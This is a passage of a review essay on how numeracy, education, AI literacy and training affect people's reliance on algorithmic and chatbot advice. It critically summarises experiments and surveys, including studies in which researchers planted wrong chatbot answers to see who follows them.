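The lay participants gave more weight to advice labeled as algorithmic, as in the earlier experiments. The professionals gave little weight to either kind, less than the usual 30%. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice appeared to come from people, but the lay participants' forecasts were more accurate when it appeared to come from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute the difference to the professionals' refusal to use the advice.

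The professionals ignored the advice, but it is less certain that this made their forecasts less accurate. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The advice on Tesla was a 20% chance, and Tesla fell short, so the advice scored 0.08. The advice on Britain's departure was 54%, which scored 0.42. The advice on sanctions was only 12%, and the event happened two days before the deadline, so the advice scored 1.55. The three scores average 0.68, while someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. Ignoring advice with that record is not obviously a mistake, and three events are too few to show how much accuracy the professionals would lose over a career by doing so.

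The comparison between professionals and lay people was also not randomized. All but three of the 70 professionals were men, and they were seven years older on average than the lay group. Still, the pattern has some support from an earlier experiment, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which practising attorneys gave less weight to advice about jury verdicts than law students did. Attorneys and law students have similar schooling, so the difference probably comes from practice or age.

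Professionals who overrule an algorithm may have good reason, since experts sometimes know things that the algorithm doesn't. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. The security professionals, though, resisted advice on all four tasks, including the man's weight and Tesla's deliveries, which the researchers had chosen because the professionals would have no special knowledge of them. Superior knowledge is therefore unlikely to fully explain their resistance.

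Numeracy and professional standing, both of which can come with education, may therefore have opposite effects on deference to algorithms. If the results of Logg and colleagues generalise, the numeracy of an actuary with a mathematics degree would make a formula's output more persuasive, but twenty years of being paid for forecasts would make all outside advice less persuasive. In a survey that records only degrees, whether education appeared to raise or lower deference would depend on how many of the graduates had become recognised experts.

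Research on schooling itself is mixed. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that more educated people trusted automated financial advice less in one study and were somewhat less satisfied with it. In a study of forecasts about crime and politics, more educated people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice. A third study found no difference in how often people with more and less education adopted AI. The first study measured attitudes, and the other two measured behaviour. The studies also covered different topics, and the review points out that educated people are also richer, which may matter more when the advice is about money.

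*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of people's preferences between AI and humans, found that aversion to AI was more pronounced in countries with high levels of education and internet use. This does not show that more educated people within those countries are more averse, since countries differ in many other ways.

### Numerate people who preferred their own estimates

The review also concludes that more numerate people react better to AI advice, but it cites only two studies for this, one of them by Logg and colleagues. A Polish study suggests the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk asked 100 people to estimate the percentile scores of real 15-year-olds on the OECD's international mathematics test. A pupil at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of the others. Participants saw five facts about each pupil, including how much the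 pupil read, how often they played online games and whether they had repeated a year.

A statistical model used the same five facts. Participants first studied its predictions for 16 pupils and learned that it was off by 20 percentiles on average. They then decided, for each of 30 more pupils, whether to make their own estimate or use the model's, without seeing the model's first. They chose the model's estimate 33% of the time, although its estimates were about 6.5 percentiles closer to the truth than their own.

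Afterwards the participants took the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four questions about probability. Each additional correct answer lowered the odds of choosing the model by about a quarter. The researchers estimated that a typical participant would choose the model about 41% of the time with no correct answers and about 18% of the time with four. They estimated a 97% probability that numeracy lowers use of the model.

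The second study, with 181 new participants, produced almost the same result. People chose the model 31% of the time, and there was again a 97% probability that more numerate people used it less. The researchers explained to some participants how the model worked and showed others its prediction after each practice estimate. Neither step made people choose the model more often, although the explanation slightly improved accuracy.

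Numerate participants rejected the model more often but did not make up for it with better estimates of their own. Numeracy had no link with accuracy once the researchers accounted for whether each estimate came from the model or the person. The effect on overall accuracy was small, however. Relying on one's own estimate instead of the model's added 6.5 percentiles of error per pupil, so choosing the model 18% rather than 41% of the time makes the average error about 1.5 percentiles larger.

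To explain why numeracy went with more reliance in one experiment and less in the other, Dzieżyk and colleagues suggest that numerate people may gamble on their own guesses. The model's predictions are reliably mediocre, whereas a person's own guess might be almost exactly right, and numerate people may care more about that chance. The researchers had also expected confidence to matter, since people who are both good with numbers and sure of it might trust themselves over the model. But in the second study, people's ratings of their own skill had no clear link with whether they relied on the model.

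Another possible explanation is that the experiments were designed differently. Logg and colleagues let participants blend the advice with their own estimates, and were interested in comparing an algorithm with other people. Dzieżyk and colleagues made Polish participants choose between the model and themselves. These participants also knew the size of the model's typical error, and numerate people are better able to see how large an error of 20 percentiles is. Numeracy may therefore make people think well of algorithms in general but judge a particular algorithm more harshly once they have figures on its performance. No one has tested this directly, and both studies found only weak links with numeracy, so one of the links may be a fluke.

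### Harder questions

People also rely on algorithms more when a question is hard, as Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) found in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. In three experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. They received advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment the advice was always correct, and labelling it as the algorithm's raised the weight participants gave it by about 0.11 on easy pictures and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, where each person saw both labels, participants gave the algorithm's advice clearly more weight only on the hard pictures.

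In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight even though nobody told them it was bad. The weight was about 11 percentage points lower for advice from the crowd and more than 14 points lower for advice from the algorithm.

Bogert and colleagues measured numeracy from their second experiment on, using a scale that ran to eleven, as in the study by Logg and colleagues. They used it as a control variable and found that the algorithm label still had its effect among people of equal numeracy. Differences in numeracy between the groups therefore did not produce the effect, but this result does not show whether the label influences numerate people more than others. That would require testing whether the size of the effect changes with numeracy.

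They did run that kind of test on a different skill, accuracy at the task itself. They expected people whose first guesses were good to favour the algorithm over a less able crowd. Accurate people did not give the algorithm significantly more weight in any of the three experiments, though the result in the third was close to significant (p = 0.052). An apparent effect in the first two came from a few extreme values.

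The result on difficulty suggests that education could lower reliance on algorithms by making questions easier for people, without changing their opinion of machines. On a question about depreciation, a florist might rely on an algorithm more than an accountant with the same attitude to algorithms, because only the florist finds the question hard. This is an inference, because Bogert and colleagues varied the pictures and not the participants' skills. However, Logg and colleagues found no link between how difficult people said the task was and how far they followed the advice.

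### Numeracy and chatbots

All these experiments gave people a number as advice, without explanation, and told them almost nothing about the algorithm. Chatbots give reasons and answer follow-up questions, and most people have now used one, so labelling advice as algorithmic may matter less. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. Whether students believed the adviser was an AI chatbot or a human expert did not significantly affect how much weight they gave the advice.

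Evidence on numeracy is sparser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and then gave a new probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Numeracy correlated weakly with accuracy (0.25) but did not predict how far people moved towards the model's answer. In fuller analyses that also accounted for topic and performance on a reasoning test, numeracy did not predict accuracy either.

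Higher numeracy was associated with more reliance on an algorithm in the 2019 paper, less in the 2020 paper and neither in the 2025 paper. The 2025 sample was about as large as the others and could have missed a modest association, and the model tested was much weaker than those people use today. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people who are good with numbers defer to chatbots much more or much less than others do.

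Recent experiments also give conflicting evidence on whether AI advice changes decisions at all, which makes any effect of numeracy harder to find. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and saw an AI recommendation. Those who started far from the recommendation ended up almost as far from it, which is roughly consistent with a weight of advice below 0.1. The study measured financial literacy and included it as a control.

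In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers, who were paid to persuade, had smaller effects. If numeracy protects people from bad advice at all, it should do so here, because a careful comparison of the two funds would show which was better.

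With a chatbot, skill can also change the advice itself. In judge-adviser experiments everyone sees the same number, but a chatbot's answer depends on the question. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 people wrote prompts asking an AI for financial advice. The researchers gave these prompts to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people and followed the results from age 22 to 90. Blumberg (2026), writing about what appears to be the same study, reports that prompts from people with lower financial literacy, and from women, drew recommendations that led to less wealth. Two people might therefore follow a chatbot equally closely and fare differently because one of them knew what to ask. If people with more and less skill rely on a chatbot to different degrees, they could also be responding sensibly to differences in the quality of its advice, and the weight of advice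 alone cannot show whether they are.

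## Knowledge of AI and willingness to rely on it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI. Of 301 people surveyed online, 64% expected those who knew more to be more receptive, and only 17% expected the opposite. All 36 senior executives surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

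Receptivity here is mainly an attitude, a person's inclination to use AI or have it used around them. One of the seven studies asked how often people had used AI tools, but none recorded what anyone did with an AI's advice.

The researchers made two tests of AI literacy. For the first, they collected 47 possible questions and cut them to 25 on the advice of data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. One asks what training data is for, and another asks for the name of the technology that makes fake videos of real people. A few have little to do with AI, such as a question about who may not see a patient's records under an American health privacy law. The second test has 17 questions, one for each skill in an existing framework of AI literacy. The chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote them. One asks which of four things does not use AI, and the answer is a basic calculator.

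### The link between lower literacy and greater receptivity

Five of the studies directly compared individuals' test scores with their receptivity. A negative number means people who knew more were less receptive.

| Study | People | What the researchers asked about | Change per extra correct answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
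| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four general statements about AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

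The correlations can be calculated from the published test statistics. In Study 4, which has the strongest link, someone with five more correct answers than another person would on average be half a point closer to preferring a human on a seven-point scale. In Study 5 the link is very weak.

People who do well on a test of AI may just be well informed in general, so in Study 3 the researchers also gave participants 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature. Scores on the two tests were fairly closely related (correlation 0.51), and people with more general knowledge also used AI less. But the link between AI literacy and AI use was just as strong after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology.

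Study 3 has a different weakness. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalyses the study's data by type of tool and finds that the overall link holds but is weakest for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, where it depends on how the analyst sets up the statistical model. The link is stronger for other tools, such as image generators and health apps, but there it mostly concerns whether people had used the tool at all, not how often. So the study is weak evidence about chatbots, the tools most likely to give people advice they might defer to.

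### Why AI might seem magical

Tully and colleagues explain the link by comparing AI to a magic trick. People who know little about AI see it write a love poem and assume that this takes feeling. They cannot see how a machine could do it, so the result seems magical, and their awe makes them want to use AI. People who know that the system learned patterns from a great deal of text are less amazed, just as a trick loses its appeal once the audience knows how it works.

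To test this, the researchers asked people in Study 4 how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." People with lower scores agreed more, and people who agreed more were more receptive. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link passed through these beliefs. The estimate was −0.01 to −0.03 of the total −0.10, so most of the link in that study has some other source. In Study 5, the path through seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe was about as large as the whole link, which was small.

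Mediation analysis cannot show which came first. People who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical. The researchers also tried to change how people thought about AI by describing AI-written songs as magical to some and as efficient to others. The link was somewhat weaker among people who read about efficiency, but the difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.38).

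Still, the researchers could rule out two obvious explanations for the link, that people who know little about AI overestimate what it can do or that they are less aware of its dangers. In Study 5, people with lower scores thought AI less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, and they were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. Both views should have made them less receptive. When the researchers compared people with equal fear and equal estimates of capability, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger. A separate survey of 202 people found that those with lower scores also thought it less ethical to give tasks to AI.

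Someone may therefore think AI is rather incompetent and somewhat sinister and still be more eager than an expert to let it plan a date. Fear may make people less receptive to AI, but in Study 5 it did not outweigh whatever drew people with low scores to it.

### Tasks that seem human and tasks that do not

If magic is the explanation, the link should disappear for tasks that nobody finds magical when a machine does them. In Study 6, the link was weaker for tasks that people thought required logic or calculation than for tasks they thought required human traits such as humour or emotion. But the 26 tasks differed in many other ways, so in Study 7 the researchers compared tasks from the same fields.

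They had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair meant to need distinctly human traits and the other to need traits that people and AI share. A separate group of 102 people then rated how far each task needed either kind, from 1 (human traits matter much more) to 7 (shared traits matter much more). The average was 3.19 for the first set and 5.96 for the second. Half of the pairs give a good idea of the range:

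| Field | Task meant to need human traits | Rating | Matched task | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Providing end-of-life care and counselling | 2.41 | Analysing medical test results | 6.36 |
| Cooking | Creating a fusion dish that represents a culture | 2.89 | Scaling up a recipe for a crowd | 6.10 |
| Hotels | Designing a memorable wedding | 3.29 | Managing room bookings | 5.90 |
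| Art | Painting an abstract picture of inner emotions | 2.10 | Copying a photorealistic portrait | 4.85 |
| News | Writing an opinionated editorial | 4.12 | Checking facts and sources | 6.03 |

A market research company then recruited 1,006 people from its consumer panel. Their average age was 51 and 77% were women. Each person saw either the ten human tasks or the ten matched ones, and rated whether they would prefer a person or an AI to make the key decision in each task, from 1 (definitely the person) to 7 (definitely the AI). They also took the 17-question test and scored 10 on average.

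People who saw the human tasks were much less willing to choose AI, by 1.17 points on average. Among them, each extra correct answer on the test lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points, as in the earlier studies. Among people who saw the matched tasks, each extra correct answer raised it by 0.08 points. Two people's scores typically differ by about three answers, so the higher scorer's preference for AI would be about a third of a point lower for human tasks and a quarter of a point higher for matched tasks. People who know more about AI therefore distinguish more sharply between the tasks it should and should not do.

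The same figures suggest that careless answers may explain part of the result. The two lines meet at about four correct answers out of 17, roughly what a person would score by guessing. At that level, people preferred AI to the same extent for both kinds of task. That fits the magic theory, but it would also happen if some people clicked through the survey without reading it. Random clicks average around the middle of a scale, so they would look like enthusiasm for AI on tasks where most people want a human. The researchers turned away anyone who failed two attention checks at the start, which would have removed some careless people but probably not all. Study 3 provides evidence that carelessness isn't the full explanation, since careless people would also have done badly on the general-knowledge questions, and controlling for those did not weaken the link.

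### Which kind of task is governing?

Study 7 included no government tasks, but the distinction applies to them too. Calculating someone's tax or working out how long a pension claim should take is much like scaling a recipe. Deciding whether a parent may keep custody of a child is more like deciding on end-of-life care, and so is deciding whether to close a town's only hospital, at least for the people who live there. If the result carries over, people who know more about AI should be more willing than others to let it process tax returns and less willing to let it decide custody.

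The result of Study 7 depends on how people see a task, and people disagree about what kind of task governing is. Those who believe, like the technocrats in the European surveys, that evidence can identify the best policy may see governing as mostly analysis. Those who think it means weighing what different people care about will see it as a human task. Knowing more about AI might therefore raise support for AI government in the first group and lower it in the second, and a survey of both would find almost no link. Nobody has tested this, and it assumes that preferences about hotels and recipes are some guide to preferences about ministers.

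People's view of the task also seems to matter more than their knowledge of AI. Switching from one set of tasks to the other moved the average answer by 1.17 points, over three times as much as three extra correct answers did in either group. A pollster who asks whether AI should "help to run public services" and one who asks whether it should "replace politicians" may find different effects of AI literacy, because respondents have different tasks in mind.

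### Why countries can differ from the people in them

In Study 1, Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries instead of individuals. They measured AI literacy with an index of AI "talent", which included the number of people with AI job titles, activity on programming sites and enrolment in AI courses. They measured receptivity with a 2021 Ipsos survey that asked online adults whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Countries' average agreement ranged from 37% to 80%. Where the talent index was twice as high, agreement was on average about six percentage points lower. The correlation was −0.60, far stronger than in any of the studies of individuals.

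A pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them. Suppose that in one country 10% of people know a lot about AI, and 80% of them welcome it, compared with 70% of everyone else. Overall, 71% of that country welcomes AI. In a second country, half the people know a lot about AI, and 50% of them welcome it, compared with 40% of the rest, which makes 45% overall. The country with more knowledge is less receptive, but within each country the people who know more are more receptive. Inferring from the national figures that knowledge makes a person less receptive is what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

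In this example, something else about the second country, perhaps its wealth or its news media, makes everybody there less keen on AI. The real data show signs of this. When the researchers compared countries with similar scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, the link with AI talent shrank by about 40%. When they entered the three components separately, each additional year of schooling in a country went with about four percentage points less agreement at the same level of AI talent. That matches the meta-analysis that found more aversion to AI in highly educated countries, but the schooling result could also reflect other differences between countries.

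The measures are also rough. A count of AI specialists is a poor measure of what an ordinary resident knows. One of the four Ipsos statements was that AI would "profoundly change" daily life within three to five years, and people who dread that change can agree too. A survey of online adults could also exaggerate receptivity in poorer countries where few people are online, because those who are may be unusually keen on technology. The evidence that individuals with lower literacy are more receptive therefore comes from the other six studies.

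### Switching answers on an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to AI advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an adviser then gave a verdict, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

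The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its verdict was right or wrong. They measured whether participants switched from their first answer, which happened in 23% of the rounds in which they had the chance.

Horowitz and Kahn measured background in AI with an index from 0 to 1 that combined three scores. Familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications) each counted for two fifths. Tested knowledge counted for only one fifth because the two quiz questions were so hard that just 25 people answered both fully correctly. The average index score was 0.23.

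The researchers expected a curve. People with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would think they understood it and rely on it too much, and people with a lot would know when to question it. The second step borrows from the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that beginners tend to overrate their skill. Their model's estimates of how often people switched on an AI's advice have roughly this shape:

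| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall at the end is less certain than it looks in the table. The 16% for the whole index matches what the published coefficients give for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The position of the peak is also unclear. In the simple averages, switching peaked near the middle of the index, at about 0.2. In the model, which accounts for age, education, country and other traits, the peak is at about 0.42, and more than three quarters of participants scored below that. So it is hard to say whether, among typical people, those with slightly more background rely on AI more or less.

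A high rate of switching also includes people who corrected a mistake on good advice, so it does not amount to automation bias. Among people in Horowitz and Kahn's study who had done badly in practice, those with the least background in AI made a good switch about half the time, while those with the most did so almost 70% of the time. This is better evidence than the curve is that knowing about AI helps people judge its advice.

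The study also found that more educated people deferred slightly more to both AI and human advice. Each step up a six-level education scale was associated with about 0.7 percentage points more switching on an AI's advice, or about 3.5 points between the least and most educated. For a human analyst's advice, the figure was about 0.5 points per step. The link with AI advice remained when the researchers compared people with the same background in AI.

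### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets knew much more about AI. About 14% answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full earlier sample, and they averaged 0.41 on the background index, compared with 0.25 for the young civilians.

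The cadets were also more likely than the civilians to call AI exciting, and more likely to call it dangerous. The share who thought AI more accurate than humans exceeded the share who disagreed by 27 points among the civilians, but fell short of it by 7 points among the cadets.

The main comparison used the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of the trials with an AI adviser, and cadets in 3.9%. When the AI's advice was wrong, an otherwise similar civilian would follow it an estimated 18% of the time and a cadet 8%. Cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. They switched answers almost twice as often when told it had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in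 both cases.

Cadets and civilians seemed no different on the opposite error, failing to take good advice, with rates of 44.4% and 45.1%. But both figures are probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 520 easy trials with an AI. The analysis includes 516, or nearly all of them.

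The study gives little support for the idea that the cadets resisted wrong advice because of their knowledge of AI. In a model that also included West Point membership, neither background in AI nor trust in AI had a detectable link with following wrong advice. However, the model allowed only for a straight-line relationship, so it would have missed a curve that rises and then falls.

Other differences could explain the gap. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. They were all training for a career in which misidentifying an aircraft could kill someone, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become far more common. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably played a part but say they cannot prove it. The result suggests that training people for a job in which they must check a machine may do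 more than teaching them about the machine.

### Why tests and self-ratings can disagree

People who rate themselves as knowledgeable about AI may rely on it more, even if people who test as knowledgeable rely on it less. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment that varied chatbots' warmth and personalisation, found that people with higher self-rated AI literacy relied more on the chatbot, although they rated its competence lower. The paper contrasts this with Tully and colleagues' results and suggests that the self-rating may partly measure confidence.

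Opposite results are possible because the two measures have so little to do with each other. Imagine 400 people, split equally into four groups by whether they score high or low on a test and whether they rate themselves high or low. The share who follow a chatbot's advice might look like this:

| | Rate themselves high | Rate themselves low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | 50% | 30% | 40% |
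| Low test score | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Among these people, those who score higher on a test of AI knowledge rely on AI 20 points less, while those who rate their own knowledge higher rely on it 20 points more. People who know little about AI but think they know a lot rely on it most.

These numbers are invented, but the teachers whom Zhang and colleagues tested do fall into such groups. Some overrated or underrated themselves, while others had never studied AI and scored low on both measures. Self-ratings were accurate for this last group. They are most misleading for people who have had some exposure to AI and overestimate what they learned from it.

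The distinction also helps explain Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Four fifths of their index came from familiarity and experience, which participants largely reported themselves. Someone who reads the news about AI may feel informed without being able to pass a test, so the rise at the start of the curve could come from growing confidence. Familiarity, the measure most like a self-rating, rose the most, from 19% to 29%, while tested knowledge rose only from 22% to 25%.

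### Specialists and the public

People who work on AI know the most about it, and they expect far more from it than other people do. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

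The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups differed in what they expected of AI in the future and in how much it helped them. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

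Knowledge is only one possible reason for the gap. People who expect great things from AI are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and once hired, they have a financial stake in its success. AI is also unusually well suited to their work. So the survey cannot show what the public would expect if they knew what the staff know.

The Pew Research Center has found a similar divide with a wider group of specialists. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed its surveys in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. American adults were increasingly worried about AI, while experts in the field were very optimistic. The public feared that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could control it.

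People can be optimistic about AI without deferring to it. An engineer can expect AI to win a Nobel Prize and still want a human judge to hear asylum cases, and in Study 7 the people who knew most about AI made that kind of distinction most sharply. Knowledge of the task may matter separately from knowledge of AI. In their review of public attitudes, Biały and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with the tasks that AI automates tended to support it less.

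## Whether more educated users check AI answers

Someone who knows a lot about AI may insist that a human judge hear asylum cases. But if the judge uses AI, this protects applicants only if the judge notices the AI's mistakes. Surveys cannot show who would notice, so researchers plant wrong answers in an AI's advice and record who follows them. Users can miss an error because they don't check the answer, or because they check it and don't see what is wrong. Education could affect both, as well as how good people think they are at checking.

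### Puzzles with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

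Participants could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It explained both right and wrong answers briefly and confidently.

The first experiment had 359 participants. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The later experiments gave some participants a 30-second limit. Others received a small payment for each right answer and were told immediately whether they had solved the puzzle.

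| Experiment | Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3 | No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3 | Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Only the people who received payment and feedback distinguished sharply between good and bad advice. Shaw and Nave changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

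This was a hard test because the planted error was the one people tend to make themselves. The chatbot often confirmed a user's first thought, so the user had no reason to stop and think. It was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on puzzles like these. The experiments therefore show who follows wrong answers better than they show how often people follow them in daily life.

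### Ability and schooling

Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and asked how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed thinking hard (need for cognition). Suppose a typical participant who consults the chatbot would follow its wrong answer 80% of the time and correct it the other 20%. The combined estimates from all three experiments imply that someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence would follow it about 60% of the time. The same increase in need for cognition would lower the rate to about 65%, while the same increase in trust in AI would raise it to about 95%.

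Ability helps, but a person who outscores about five in six others on the intelligence test would still follow most of the wrong answers. Payment and feedback lowered the average rate across people of all abilities by about as much as higher ability did. The effect of ability was larger in the first experiment, where the same calculation gives a rate of 48%. In the second, intelligence had no detectable link with following the chatbot, but that analysis seems to combine right and wrong advice. Able users should follow good advice more and bad advice less, so the two tendencies could have cancelled out.

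These puzzles also favour able people in a way that other questions might not, because anyone who can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle can see that "10 cents" is wrong. But a skilled mathematician who asks a chatbot about tenancy law cannot spot an invented court ruling by reasoning alone.

Shaw and Nave's analysis covers intelligence but not schooling. Horowitz and Kahn measured schooling and found that more educated people switched answers more often, but the extra switches included some to right answers, so this finding does not show who caught more errors.

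### Who looks for a second source

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot showed its answer first, and it was wrong on three of the six. One question asked which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot chose Asian elephants. The study of elephants came five years later and became more famous. Participants could visit any website, as people can outside the laboratory, and a browser extension recorded which sites they opened.

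Whether people checked depended largely on habit. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's accuracy on a question made no detectable difference to whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check.

Participants also rated their own knowledge of chatbots and AI. Those with higher ratings did not check significantly more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. On those questions, the statistical model predicts that a typical participant would find the right answer about 15% of the time, and someone one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge about 21%. People with higher ratings did not accept the chatbot's wrong answers significantly less often, so much of their advantage may have come from being better at picking the right answer from the remaining three after rejecting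 the chatbot's.

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) finds that AI literacy predicted how undergraduates relied on AI for their writing but not how much they relied on it, which depended mainly on motivation.

Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a friendly one that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The estimates imply that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer about 35% of the time from the neutral chatbot and 53% from the friendly one. Only seven people mentioned the friendliness when asked how they had decided what to trust.

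About two thirds of Yazan and colleagues' participants had at least a bachelor's degree, but the study left education out of its models and so did not estimate its effect. More educated participants tended to be older, and older participants rated their knowledge of chatbots lower. A degree and familiarity with chatbots may therefore have had opposite effects on the same person.

People who tended to consult a second AI tool were more accurate overall, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot's mistake.

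### Teaching people to check

If checking AI answers is a habit, teaching might change it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and the others read only a general introduction. All of them then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and could accept each solution or choose another answer.

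Overall, the pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. The two groups differed like this:

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right solution | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Over eight puzzles, the average pupil who read the full text rejected about 0.3 more wrong solutions than the others and about 0.7 more right ones. Only the difference for right solutions was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT's solutions in general without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Pupils who took longer to decide also accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected more right ones. The experiment had so few pupils, though, that it could have missed a modest benefit.

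The results also show that doubting an answer helps little without the skill to correct it. Pupils rejected a wrong ChatGPT solution and found the right one in only 15% of cases. In another 33%, they rejected it but made a mistake of their own. The puzzles came from a competition category for pupils four or five years younger, so they were difficult because of the reasoning, not because they required advanced mathematics.

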